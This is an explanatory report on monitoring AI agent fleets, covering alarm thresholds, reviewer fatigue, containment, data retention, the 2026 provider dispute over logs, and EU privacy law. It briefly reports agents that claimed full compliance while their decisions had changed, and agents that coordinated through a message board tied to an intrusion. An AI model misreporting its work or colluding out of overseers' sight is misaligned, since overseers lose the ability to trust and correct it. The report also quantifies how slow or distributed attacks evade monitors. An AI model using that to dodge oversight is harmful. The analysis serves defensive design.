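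The company can reduce the total number of alarms by comparing only accounts that share a rare detail, or by making each test stricter, though stricter tests miss more weak patterns. Evidence from other sessions therefore saves reviewers work most reliably when they use it to explain or combine existing alarms. A search across the fleet needs its own limit on alarms.

### What a reviewer has to decide

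The reviewer has to decide whether the unusual behaviour was wrong. Snowflake's first announcement lists four things to establish: who started the task, whether they had authority, whether the agent stayed within the request, and what effect it had. For the 3,000 customer records read overnight, the reviewer needs the original instruction, the employee's role, the permissions used and the destination of the data. A list of recent updates and the figures for similar copies of the agent would help rule out a common cause.

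Snowflake lets reviewers confirm a detection, mark the work as legitimate or ask for more context. They must give a written reason, which nobody can later overwrite. The third option is important because without it, reviewers would have to decide even when they lacked evidence. Snowflake also treats a flag as a starting point for investigation, not as a conclusion about a person, who may have a legal right to contest it. The company's agreement with its provider and customers determines how much of the conversation a reviewer may read.

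Some reviews also require knowledge of the field the agent works in. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank's agent that flags a new client. A reviewer has to judge whether the flag was defensible or discriminatory, and experience sorting security alerts is not enough for that.

Reviewers make mistakes, and overloaded reviewers probably make more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

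An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack that came after 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time if the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never if it sent 26%. Turan assumed the decline in reviewers' reliability, so the simulation can't show how quickly real people tire, and quick approvals may tire them differently from four-hour investigations. But it does show why a company should count reviews per person as well as alarms.

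Fresh reviewers may also disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than this, but written criteria would help either way.

*READY or Not* (2026) calculates how reviewers' success rate affects the share of cases a company must send them to reach a set level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% increased the average share by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of 496 policies sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

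A company will also struggle to measure what its detector misses. With 4 harmful sessions in 2 million, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of containing even one. Planting test attacks is more practical and also shows whether reviewers are still paying attention, but it tests only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant.

### Responses short of a shutdown

Because most alarms are false, the first response should usually be cheap and reversible. The furniture company might use these steps:

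| Response | Example | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save the trace and watch the next sessions | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Question | Ask the employee why she needed 40 addresses | A few minutes, and perhaps some trust |
| Limit | Require approval for refunds by copy 212 | Slower service |
| Suspend | Pause copy 212 and reassign its tickets | Small, unless it was halfway through a task |
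| Revoke credentials | Block the login that copy 212 uses | Every agent that shares the login stops |

The company should save the evidence before questioning an employee, because the questioning may warn a thief. Asking the agent is less useful, since the agents in Kang and Hsu's study claimed full compliance whether or not their decisions had changed.

Whether to suspend an agent depends on how much harm it could do as well as the probability that the alarm is real. If 1.6% of alarms are real, suspending every flagged agent is worthwhile only if each correct suspension prevents more than about 62 times the harm that each wrongful one causes. Turan's simulation sets the harm of letting a forbidden action through at 50 times that of a false alarm. At that ratio, the provider would lose more from 200 wrongful suspensions than it would gain from 3.2 correct ones.

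Suspending some agents is much more disruptive than suspending others. The furniture company can suspend copy 212 on fairly weak evidence because the other 499 copies can take over its tickets. But an agent that is moving customer records to a new database may leave half of them unusable if it stops suddenly. Where possible, the company should let such an agent reach a safe stopping point, or block only its outside connections.

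Severe alarms can't wait for a four-hour investigation, because one call can delete a table. AWS therefore recommends automatic containment within minutes once an anomaly exceeds a set severity. The software first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then blocks its credentials, and finally notifies dependent workflows so they can switch to a fallback.

Stopping the program is not enough, because it could restart with the same identity and permissions. AWS blocks the agent's access but keeps its role so that investigators can still examine it. The software saves the evidence before it blocks access, so the agent can keep acting in the meantime. If money or data is already leaving, the company should pause the agent's outgoing actions first.

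Credentials also determine how precisely the company can respond. If all 500 copies share the "support-read" login, blocking it to stop copy 212 shuts down the whole support desk. If each copy has its own credential, the company can stop one and leave the others working.

AWS recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return, and that the company test the whole procedure every quarter. The approval rule prevents a hurried employee from restoring a compromised agent, but also prolongs every wrongful suspension. For a single support copy, one reviewer's written decision is probably enough. An agent that can make payments or change other agents' permissions justifies the second approval.

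## How long activity data is kept, and by whom

A monitor can find a pattern across sessions only if it keeps some record of the earlier ones. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia making this point about an OpenAI monitor for customers whose data OpenAI has promised not to keep. The monitor may need the full text of every conversation, or only a running total for each account. What an organisation keeps, and for how long, limits which attacks it can detect.

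### How slowly an attacker can work

The retention window is the time an organisation keeps activity data before deleting it. In the 50-session example, each session of a divided task scores 0.8 higher on average than a harmless one, and the threshold allows one false alarm per 10,000 groups. To catch the task 80% of the time, the company needs n linked sessions, where

0.8√n − 3.72 = 0.84.

A normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stays below 0.84 about 80% of the time. Using 0.84 gives n ≈ 33 sessions. A 30-day window holds that many of the attacker's sessions only if he runs at least 1.1 a day. If he works more slowly, the company deletes his early sessions before it has collected 33.

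The table shows how often a single check of the window catches a 50-session task:

| Attacker's pace | Sessions in 30 days | Caught | Sessions in 90 days | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 50 | 97% | 50 | 97% |
| One a day | 30 | 75% | 50 | 97% |
| One every two days | 15 | 27% | 45 | 95% |
| One every three days | 10 | 12% | 30 | 75% |
| One a week | 4 | 1.7% | 12 | 17% |

A slow attacker has to get past several checks. If he runs ten sessions in each of five successive 30-day windows, the company catches him at least once about 46% of the time, compared with 97% if it added all 50 scores. But he also needs five months for a task that would otherwise take 25 days.

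When an attacker shares an account with its owner, the owner's harmless activity means the company needs data from a longer period to detect the attacker. If each runs one session a day, the company needs about 65 days of data for 80% detection instead of 33.

Many attacks are much faster than this. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion 12 days after the agents began using their message board, so 30 days of records would have covered the whole episode. Slow drift, such as the support agent's rising refund rate, can take many months, but the company could detect it by recording the refund rate each day, without keeping any conversations.

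### What to keep besides the full text

The furniture company can choose among records that differ greatly in detail:

| Data | Example | Allows | Reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | Messages and tool results | Reading a session, or running a new detector on old activity | Everything in the conversation |
| Derived features | Four look-ups, one email, 90 seconds | Baselines and comparisons between versions | Work habits, and customers' identities if the record includes them |
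| Risk scores | 0.8 | Running totals for each account | That software found somebody suspicious |
| Aggregate counts | 16% of complaints refunded | Finding drift in the whole fleet | Little, unless the group is small |

Storage space is rarely a reason to avoid keeping full content. If the text of a support session takes 50 kilobytes, 900,000 sessions over 30 days take 45 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. A stronger reason is that thieves, curious employees and courts could then gain access to all of those conversations. The New York Times' copyright lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

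Only full content lets the company investigate a question it had not thought of before. The employee who collects addresses four at a time scores 0 in every session, so a year of stored scores also totals 0. If the company later decides to check whether those customers had contacted it, it needs the text or at least the customer numbers. Replacing the numbers with fingerprints gives limited protection, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the fingerprints of all 100,000 customer numbers and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation means that only people who hold the key can do this.

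It can be useful to keep scores longer than the conversations they came from. The company could keep a cumulative sum for each account for a year and delete conversations after 30 days. However, if an attacker works once a week, the reviewer who receives the alarm will find only about four of the attacker's sessions. The company could keep sessions that score above 2 for longer, which would preserve about 680 harmless sessions a day and about 6 of the attacker's 50. Six sessions may be enough to recognise the attacker's task, but probably not to reconstruct it.

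Under zero data retention arrangements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. A provider that keeps such results for each account could add them up without storing any prompts. Whether it also needs the text to detect an attack depends on how often individual results contain some sign of one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on this.

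### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The change affected organisations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic said it made the change because of attacks spread over many requests. Its staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and every access was recorded in a log that reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required longer storage.

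Thirty days was not unusual. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. The dispute was about business customers that had negotiated an exemption and would lose it if they wanted the best models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from several companies, Fable 5 would reject customers' requests unless they had explicitly permitted data sharing.

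Many customers found this difficult to accept, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a company would have to tell its own customers that another firm held their data, and update its contracts. Some companies also restricted who could see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lacked the clearance that the companies' own staff had. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that customers objected to who did the review rather than to review itself. This fits Anthropic's account, but Anthropic chose which objections to report.

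In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data log requirement would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches related interactions for misuse without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

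The two companies agreed that they had to compare requests over time. According to Gogia, they disagreed about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals it keeps. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer.

On 1 September Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system developed with more than 100 customers that would let a customer store the data in its own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away under pressure from enterprises.

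The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The exemption let eligible customers use the models without retention for almost 12 weeks. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, or that losing them would be worse than going without the detection.

The public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened on 23 November. Metz reports in Bloomberg (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*) that customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days. The main change is therefore who holds them. Anthropic has never explained why the period is 30 days, as Help Net Security pointed out in September, and it had not said how much of the stored period its software examines at once. If the software examines only a week, the 50-session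 calculation reaches 80% only when an attacker runs nearly five sessions a day.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing another product, Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them. OpenAI described it as an alpha version and had not set a price.

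Both companies' arrangements have gaps that affect fleets of agents. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the new safeguards on Anthropic's own platform cover requests through its main programming interface, but do not automatically cover batch results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. According to OpenAI's documentation, its interface for agents is ineligible for zero data retention, and OpenAI keeps the data those agents need until somebody deletes it. The furniture company would therefore get more privacy by running its support agents on its own servers than by having the provider host them.

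### How the designs differ

OpenAI has two versions of Private Safety Processing. In one, customers with zero data retention supply the storage. In the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
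| Storage | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI |
| Keys | Customer's keys optional for eligible organisations | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's, according to the August preview |
| Software reads | Prompts and outputs | Prompts, outputs and sometimes the model's reasoning | Related prompts and outputs | Related prompts and outputs |
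| Provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | An alert and metadata | Type and severity of the activity | Type and severity of the activity |
| Who reviews the content | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| Exceptions | Longer storage if flagged or legally required | Some features not covered | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | The same images, and review required by law |

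In Anthropic's newer design, its software runs at the cloud service and examines the stored data in what Metz calls occasional 15-minute scans. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic still checks individual requests in real time, because scans of stored data can't block an action.

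If a scan finds a problem, the software creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this record contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

That team may not be able to open the evidence. Exame reports that the safety records are stored in a protected format that customers' staff can't read directly. An identifier is then useful only if the team can find the same session in the company's own logs. A company that keeps no such logs, perhaps for the same privacy reasons that led it to ask for zero data retention, would receive an alarm it can't investigate. Gogia similarly argues that OpenAI's design moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer instead of removing it.

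OpenAI uses its limited signal to decide whether to act against an account. This is risky if false alarms are common. For the provider with 2 million daily sessions, only 1.6% of alarms were real, and a category and a severity rating would not show which alarms were real. A customer can share the conversation to appeal, but doing so gives OpenAI the text the customer had paid to keep private.

Sending alarms to the customer also relies on the customer being honest. An attacker who controls the account learns from the alarm which activities the monitor has detected. Both companies reduce this risk by restricting the arrangements to eligible organisations, and both also receive an alert. They may still find it hard to act against a customer that says it investigated and found nothing.

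OpenAI's promise also has conditions. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to move a specific customer to Private Retention for some models, with written notice. A stricter option, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep flagged content and have people read it if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two providers' policies are closer than the argument in August suggested, since each can require some customers to accept retention.

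### Keys, sealed hardware and added noise

*Customer-held keys* prevent anyone who steals a copy of the stored data from reading it. Typically, software encrypts each record with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key the customer controls. To read a record, the monitor sends a request to the customer's key service to decrypt the record's key. The service logs the request and can reject it.

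Encryption doesn't protect a record while a program is reading it. A model normally needs readable text to answer a prompt, and a monitor needs it to judge a trace, so whoever controls the machine could copy that text from memory while they work. Encryption also doesn't protect the record from an employee of the customer who has permission to use the keys. If the customer withdraws the monitor's permission, monitoring stops, so the provider needs a rule for that case, such as suspending access to its most capable models.

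*Confidential computing* is meant to protect text while a program uses it. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't look inside. In a step called remote attestation, the customer's software asks the hardware for a signed fingerprint of the loaded program. It sends data only if the fingerprint matches that of an approved program. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI's product uses this kind of hardware.

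Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. An approved monitor could contain a flaw that copies prompts into its alerts. Restricting the form of the alerts limits how much can leak. If each alert contains only one of ten categories and one of four severity levels, it has 40 possible values and carries at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. A malicious program would need about 1,500 alerts to leak a kilobyte, or somewhat fewer if it also used their timing. Even if the monitor works correctly, a provider that sees a series of biology alerts from a drug company might be able to infer what the company is researching.

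*private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that customers also have to trust the hardware maker, the network operators and the abuse monitor itself. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so somebody has to inspect the new version before customers approve it, but a provider that has just discovered an attack may want to change its detector within an hour.

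Private Inference doesn't replace Private Safety Processing, because it hides a prompt during processing but doesn't detect whether the prompt is part of an attack. A system that uses both must either run the monitor in sealed hardware too or let prompts leave that hardware so the monitor can read them.

*Differential privacy* protects the results of a calculation instead of the stored text. It adds random noise so that the result is almost equally likely with or without one customer's data:

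Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in that customer's data, M is the calculation including its noise, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose a provider wants a daily total of suspicious sessions across all its customers. If one customer can contribute up to 50 and ε is 0.5, the standard method adds noise with a scale of 50 / 0.5 = 100, or a standard deviation of about 141. The provider would easily notice 5,000 suspicious sessions spread over hundreds of customers, but not a 50-session task at one customer. More data from other customers wouldn't help, because the method hides whether any one customer's sessions are in the total.

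Repeated reports weaken the guarantee. After 30 daily totals, the values of ε can add up to 15, and e^15 is about 3.3 million, so almost no formal protection is left. The provider could add more noise each day, but it would then miss larger attacks. Neither company mentions differential privacy in its announcement.

### Attacks spread over several customers

Suppose a thief has stolen credentials from ten companies and runs five sessions of a divided task at each. As with ten unlinked accounts, separate monitors would catch some part of the task only about 24% of the time. Keeping the data longer wouldn't help, because each monitor would still have data from only five sessions.

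Anthropic says effective detection requires correlating data across time and accounts. In its announcement, it doesn't explain how a monitor that reads one customer's storage would link an account there to an account at another company. OpenAI also wants to detect coordination between accounts, but if only a category and a severity rating leave each customer, an analyst can't tell from them whether two alerts concern the same attacker. Ten similar alerts in one week would be some evidence of a shared attacker, but those alerts would occur only if each customer's share of the attack was large enough to trigger one.

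The loss may be modest. An attacker who opens ordinary accounts normally has no exemption from retention, so the provider can still compare activity across those accounts. Help Net Security cites an Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If one customer's storage held all of that activity, a monitor there could link the attacks on all the organisations.

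Stolen business credentials are the harder case, and Anthropic says it has seen them used in real misuse. The customer's own monitor can compare the thief's activity with the real owner's, but if the thief takes only a little from each company, each customer sees only a small anomaly and has no strong reason to investigate.

Sharing fingerprints is a possible compromise. Each customer's monitor could calculate a keyed fingerprint of a rare detail, such as the address of a server that received stolen data, and send only the fingerprint to the provider. If ten customers sent the same fingerprint, the provider could warn them all without seeing the address. The provider would still learn that the ten had something in common, and anyone with the key could test guesses about what that was. The method also detects only exact matches, so an attacker could defeat it by using a new server for each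 customer.

The provider also loses a way to improve its detectors. Anthropic used Clio to find that its classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, and this required comparing many real conversations. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its staff can't read the conversations, and it has promised not to train classifiers on them. It therefore depends on what customers report, and they are more likely to report a false alarm than an attack nobody noticed.

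Customer-held storage also makes it harder to search old activity for a newly discovered attack. Investigators could search for traces of the agents' message board because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. If customers held the data, the provider would have to send the search to every customer's environment, and customers would have to allow it. This seems workable, but the search would reach back only as far as each customer's retention window.

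### Checking the providers' claims

Gogia thinks Private Safety Processing is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the difficult part. In August, The Next Web noted that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim until it published a technical white paper. OpenAI now cites that paper in its documentation, along with a guide for customers who have to set up the storage. A published design helps outsiders look for weaknesses, but it can't show that the running system follows the design.

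The location of retained data has been unclear. AWS's documentation from the launch of Fable 5 says Bedrock shares prompts and outputs with Anthropic, while Anthropic's later help page says the retained data stays in AWS. The arrangement may have changed between the two dates, but a customer reading both could not tell which applied to its own data.

Customers who hold their own key can check its log to see when somebody unlocked a record and with which credential. If the monitor is supposed to scan the storage twice a day, requests at other times deserve an explanation. The log can't show what the monitor did with the text afterwards. Deletion is even harder to verify, because a record that a file was deleted doesn't prove that no other copy existed.

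A customer can also test detection by having its own staff run a harmless imitation of a divided task, with the provider's agreement. If the monitor caught 16 of 20 tests, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, but with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Several customers could combine their results for a better estimate. They should also vary the pace of the tests, because catching a test that finishes in an afternoon doesn't show that the monitor would catch an attacker who works once a week.

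Remote attestation allows stronger checks if the provider lets independent experts inspect the approved program. They would need to read its source code, build it themselves and confirm that the fingerprint matches the one the hardware reports. Customers would still have to trust the experts' judgement and the hardware, but they would no longer rely only on the provider's word.

Inspectors inside the company can examine what customers can't, such as employees' access rights and backup systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. For Private Safety Processing, the assessors could trace one flagged session from the customer's storage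 to the final alert and list every program and person able to read the text along the way.

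## Privacy and data protection law

Records of an agent's behaviour often also describe a person's. The furniture company's sample record shows that employee E-114 asked about customer C-7741 at 14:03 on 6 October. Three months of her records would show when she starts work, how long she takes for lunch, how many tickets she handles in an hour and which days she was absent. The company may have collected them to learn how copy 212 behaves, but it could profile her just by sorting them by employee.

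The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. Information linked to an employee number counts, because the company can look up the name. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, notes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that logs hold information about an agent's users, the people whose data it processes, and sometimes people who should not be in the logs. It lists behaviour profiles of employees among the threats that arise even when the data is used lawfully.

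Outsiders are the easiest group to overlook. Suppose a customer writes, "Please leave the bed with my neighbour, Mrs Ortiz, because I have chemotherapy on Friday." The trace then contains information about the customer's health and the neighbour's name, and neither is needed for monitoring. Mrs Ortiz has never dealt with the company and does not know that the trace exists.

How much an agent's profile reveals about one person depends on how the company assigns the work. If it assigns customer tickets at random, an agent's average number of look-ups reflects hundreds of customers and no particular employee. But if a coding agent works for one developer all day, its profile is practically a profile of that developer. An average across a fleet of 500 agents is normally not personal data.

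Replacing "E-114" with a code, which lawyers call pseudonymisation, doesn't take the records outside the GDPR. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, data remain personal if somebody can link them back to a person, according to a summary by Europrivacy, a certification scheme. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice qualified this in *EDPS v SRB*, holding that coded data might not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A coded record can therefore be personal data for the furniture company, which holds the key, but not for an outside firm that receives the record without the key.

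### The GDPR applied to the support agent

Suppose the company's staff and customers are in Spain. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means, however autonomous it is, so the company remains responsible if copy 212 reads more data than it should.

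The company needs a legal basis for monitoring. Consent is a poor choice, since an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The most likely basis is legitimate interest. For this, the company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. The AEPD accepts this basis for cybersecurity work that is necessary and proportionate.

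Necessity is the hardest thing for the company to show. If a limit of 100 look-ups a day would prevent the theft it fears, it can hardly justify a year-long profile of every employee. It would have to show what the profile detects that the limit misses, such as a thief who takes five records a day. A vendor's promise is weak evidence of this without a detection rate. The balance also depends on what the company records and whether staff know about it. A daily count intrudes less than the full text of an employee's requests, and staff who know about the count have less reason to feel spied on.

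The GDPR prohibits the use of health data and some other sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, so a legitimate interest is not enough to justify using the ticket's mention of chemotherapy. The company can avoid most of this problem by building its baseline from tool calls instead of text.

Under *purpose limitation*, a company that collects records to detect theft can't freely use them for something else. A manager would be tempted to use a dataset describing normal work for performance reviews. Any new purpose must normally be compatible with the original one, and the AEPD says the company must tell people before the new use begins. Giving only the security team access to the baseline makes undisclosed reuse less likely.

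*Data minimisation* begins with what the agent reads. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. In the furniture company's sample record, the employee wanted a delivery address, but the look-up also returned the customer's last ten orders. A tool that returned only the address would reduce both the data a thief could take and the data in the trace.

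The AEPD recommends keeping only essential log data, pseudonymising it, and unlinking a user's actions when the link is unnecessary. It also recommends monitoring long-term query patterns, which can reveal a task split across several queries, but a company can't do this once it has unlinked a user's queries. The company could instead link them under a code and withhold the key from analysts, so that a reviewer learns the employee's name only when an alarm justifies it.

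Under the GDPR's rule on *storage limitation*, a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The rule sets no fixed period, so the company has to derive each one from how it uses the data. For example, a detector that looks back 90 days does not justify keeping employees' records for three years.

An *impact assessment* is compulsory when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The AEPD says that using agents does not automatically require one, but EU regulators have published nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. This monitor shows at least four: it scores people, observes them systematically, combines datasets and concerns employees, who are in a weak position to object. The company should therefore carry out an assessment before the monitor starts collecting data.

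The rule on automated decisions gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Pausing agent copy 212 doesn't have such an effect on anyone. Automatically closing a customer's account might, and automatically dismissing an employee certainly would.

Having a person approve a result does not always prevent it from counting as an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approves every alarm because there is no time to read the trace may therefore provide little legal or practical protection.

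### Is the provider a processor or a controller?

A processor handles personal data on a controller's instructions. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) makes the customer the controller and OpenAI the processor. It includes "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" in the work OpenAI does on the customer's behalf, and so treats monitoring as part of the service the customer ordered.

A contract alone can't settle who the controller is, because under the GDPR a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The European Data Protection Board lets processors choose technical details, but reserves the essential choices for controllers: which data to use, whom it covers, how long to use it and who can access it.

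Anthropic made most of those choices for its 30-day rule, including the purpose, the period and who could read flagged material. It therefore looks like a controller for the monitoring, even if it remains a processor when it answers prompts.

The opposing argument is that customers themselves switch on retention and that any processor must keep its service secure. This is convincing for a monitor that detects a stolen password on the customer's own account, but less so for one that looks for espionage against other organisations. Comparing one customer's data with another's is also hard to describe as work on behalf of either.

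If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis and must inform people such as E-114 and Mrs Ortiz, unless an exemption applies, for example because contacting them would take disproportionate effort. The furniture company would need a basis for passing their data to the provider for monitoring. If the provider is only a processor, the customer could in principle instruct it to stop monitoring.

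The provider may still be a controller if the data is kept in the customer's own storage, because the Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a controller without access to the data. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so the furniture company may still have to monitor its employees itself, and it would clearly be a controller for that monitoring.

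### Six months of logs under the AI Act

While the GDPR limits how long a company may keep data, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum for some logs. *Article 26* of the Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, as far as they control them, for at least six months. High-risk systems include those listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, and AI used in certain regulated products. The six-month rule would therefore cover the traces of an agent that ranks a company's job applicants, but probably not those of a support agent that answers questions about the same company's furniture deliveries.

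EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the matching duty for providers to keep the logs under their control. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name. If the furniture company builds a recruitment agent on another firm's model, it may therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

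These duties were due to begin for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For a fleet of agents already on the market, coverage may depend on whether a new model version counts as a significant design change.

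The AI Act and the GDPR appear to conflict when a log contains personal data that the company no longer needs for detection. The AI Act addresses this by making its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to other law, in particular "Union law on the protection of personal data". The amended Act also states that, apart from two provisions, it does not affect the GDPR.

The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for keeping data, so that wording doesn't give companies a shorter period. The more workable reading is that the AI Act gives the company a legal reason to keep a log for six months, and the GDPR limits what the log contains and who can use it. The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. A record of each tool call and its outcome can serve both purposes without including the customer's remarks about chemotherapy.

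For a high-risk agent, the company could set periods like these:

| Data | Kept for | Reason | Who can identify the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of sessions | 30 days | Investigating alarms | Reviewers, after an alarm |
| Short action records with coded names | Six months | The AI Act and comparisons over time | Whoever holds the key |
| Evidence in an open case | Until the case and any appeal end | Deciding and contesting the case | Reviewers and the employee |
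| Daily averages for the fleet | Several years | Detecting slow drift | Nobody, if the groups are large |

The company chose the 30-day period and would have to extend it if it couldn't understand the system's decisions from the short records. If an employee asks for deletion in the second month, the company can refuse to delete records that the law requires it to keep, but that doesn't let it keep everything stored with them.

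Zero data retention at the model provider can also be compatible with the logging duty. The AEPD recommends a "no log" policy for components that serve several activities, such as the language model. It recommends that each activity have a separate log under the controller's own rules. The furniture company would keep separate logs for recruitment and support, and the model provider would not keep a log of either activity.

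### Monitoring employees

The monitor may itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A related entry covers decisions about the terms of employment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), that entry applies even when a person formally makes the decision, if they rely significantly on the system's output. It does not apply to decisions as minor as choosing somebody's desk or lunch break.

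The product may still fall in the employment category even if it is called a security tool. The draft excludes pure cybersecurity tools from the critical infrastructure category because they are not "safety components", but that term has no role in the employment category. Classification depends on the product's intended purpose. A monitor designed to score E-114 against her colleagues is probably in the employment category, while one that compares the 500 copies without employee numbers probably is not.

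An exemption for systems that detect deviations from earlier decision-making patterns seems to fit behavioural baselines, but the example in the Commission's draft is an audit of completed hiring decisions using anonymised data. The Commission also says in the draft that a system that profiles people cannot use the exemptions. The draft is not final, so these boundaries may change.

If the monitor is high-risk, the company must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and assign competent people to oversee it. The company must also keep the monitor's own logs for at least six months. This can require it to keep a record of which workers looked suspicious, which is another reason to use coded names.

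Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act itself does. In Germany, works councils have a say when employers introduce technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The furniture company's logs can do this whatever their purpose, so a German branch would probably need its works council's agreement before building a baseline.

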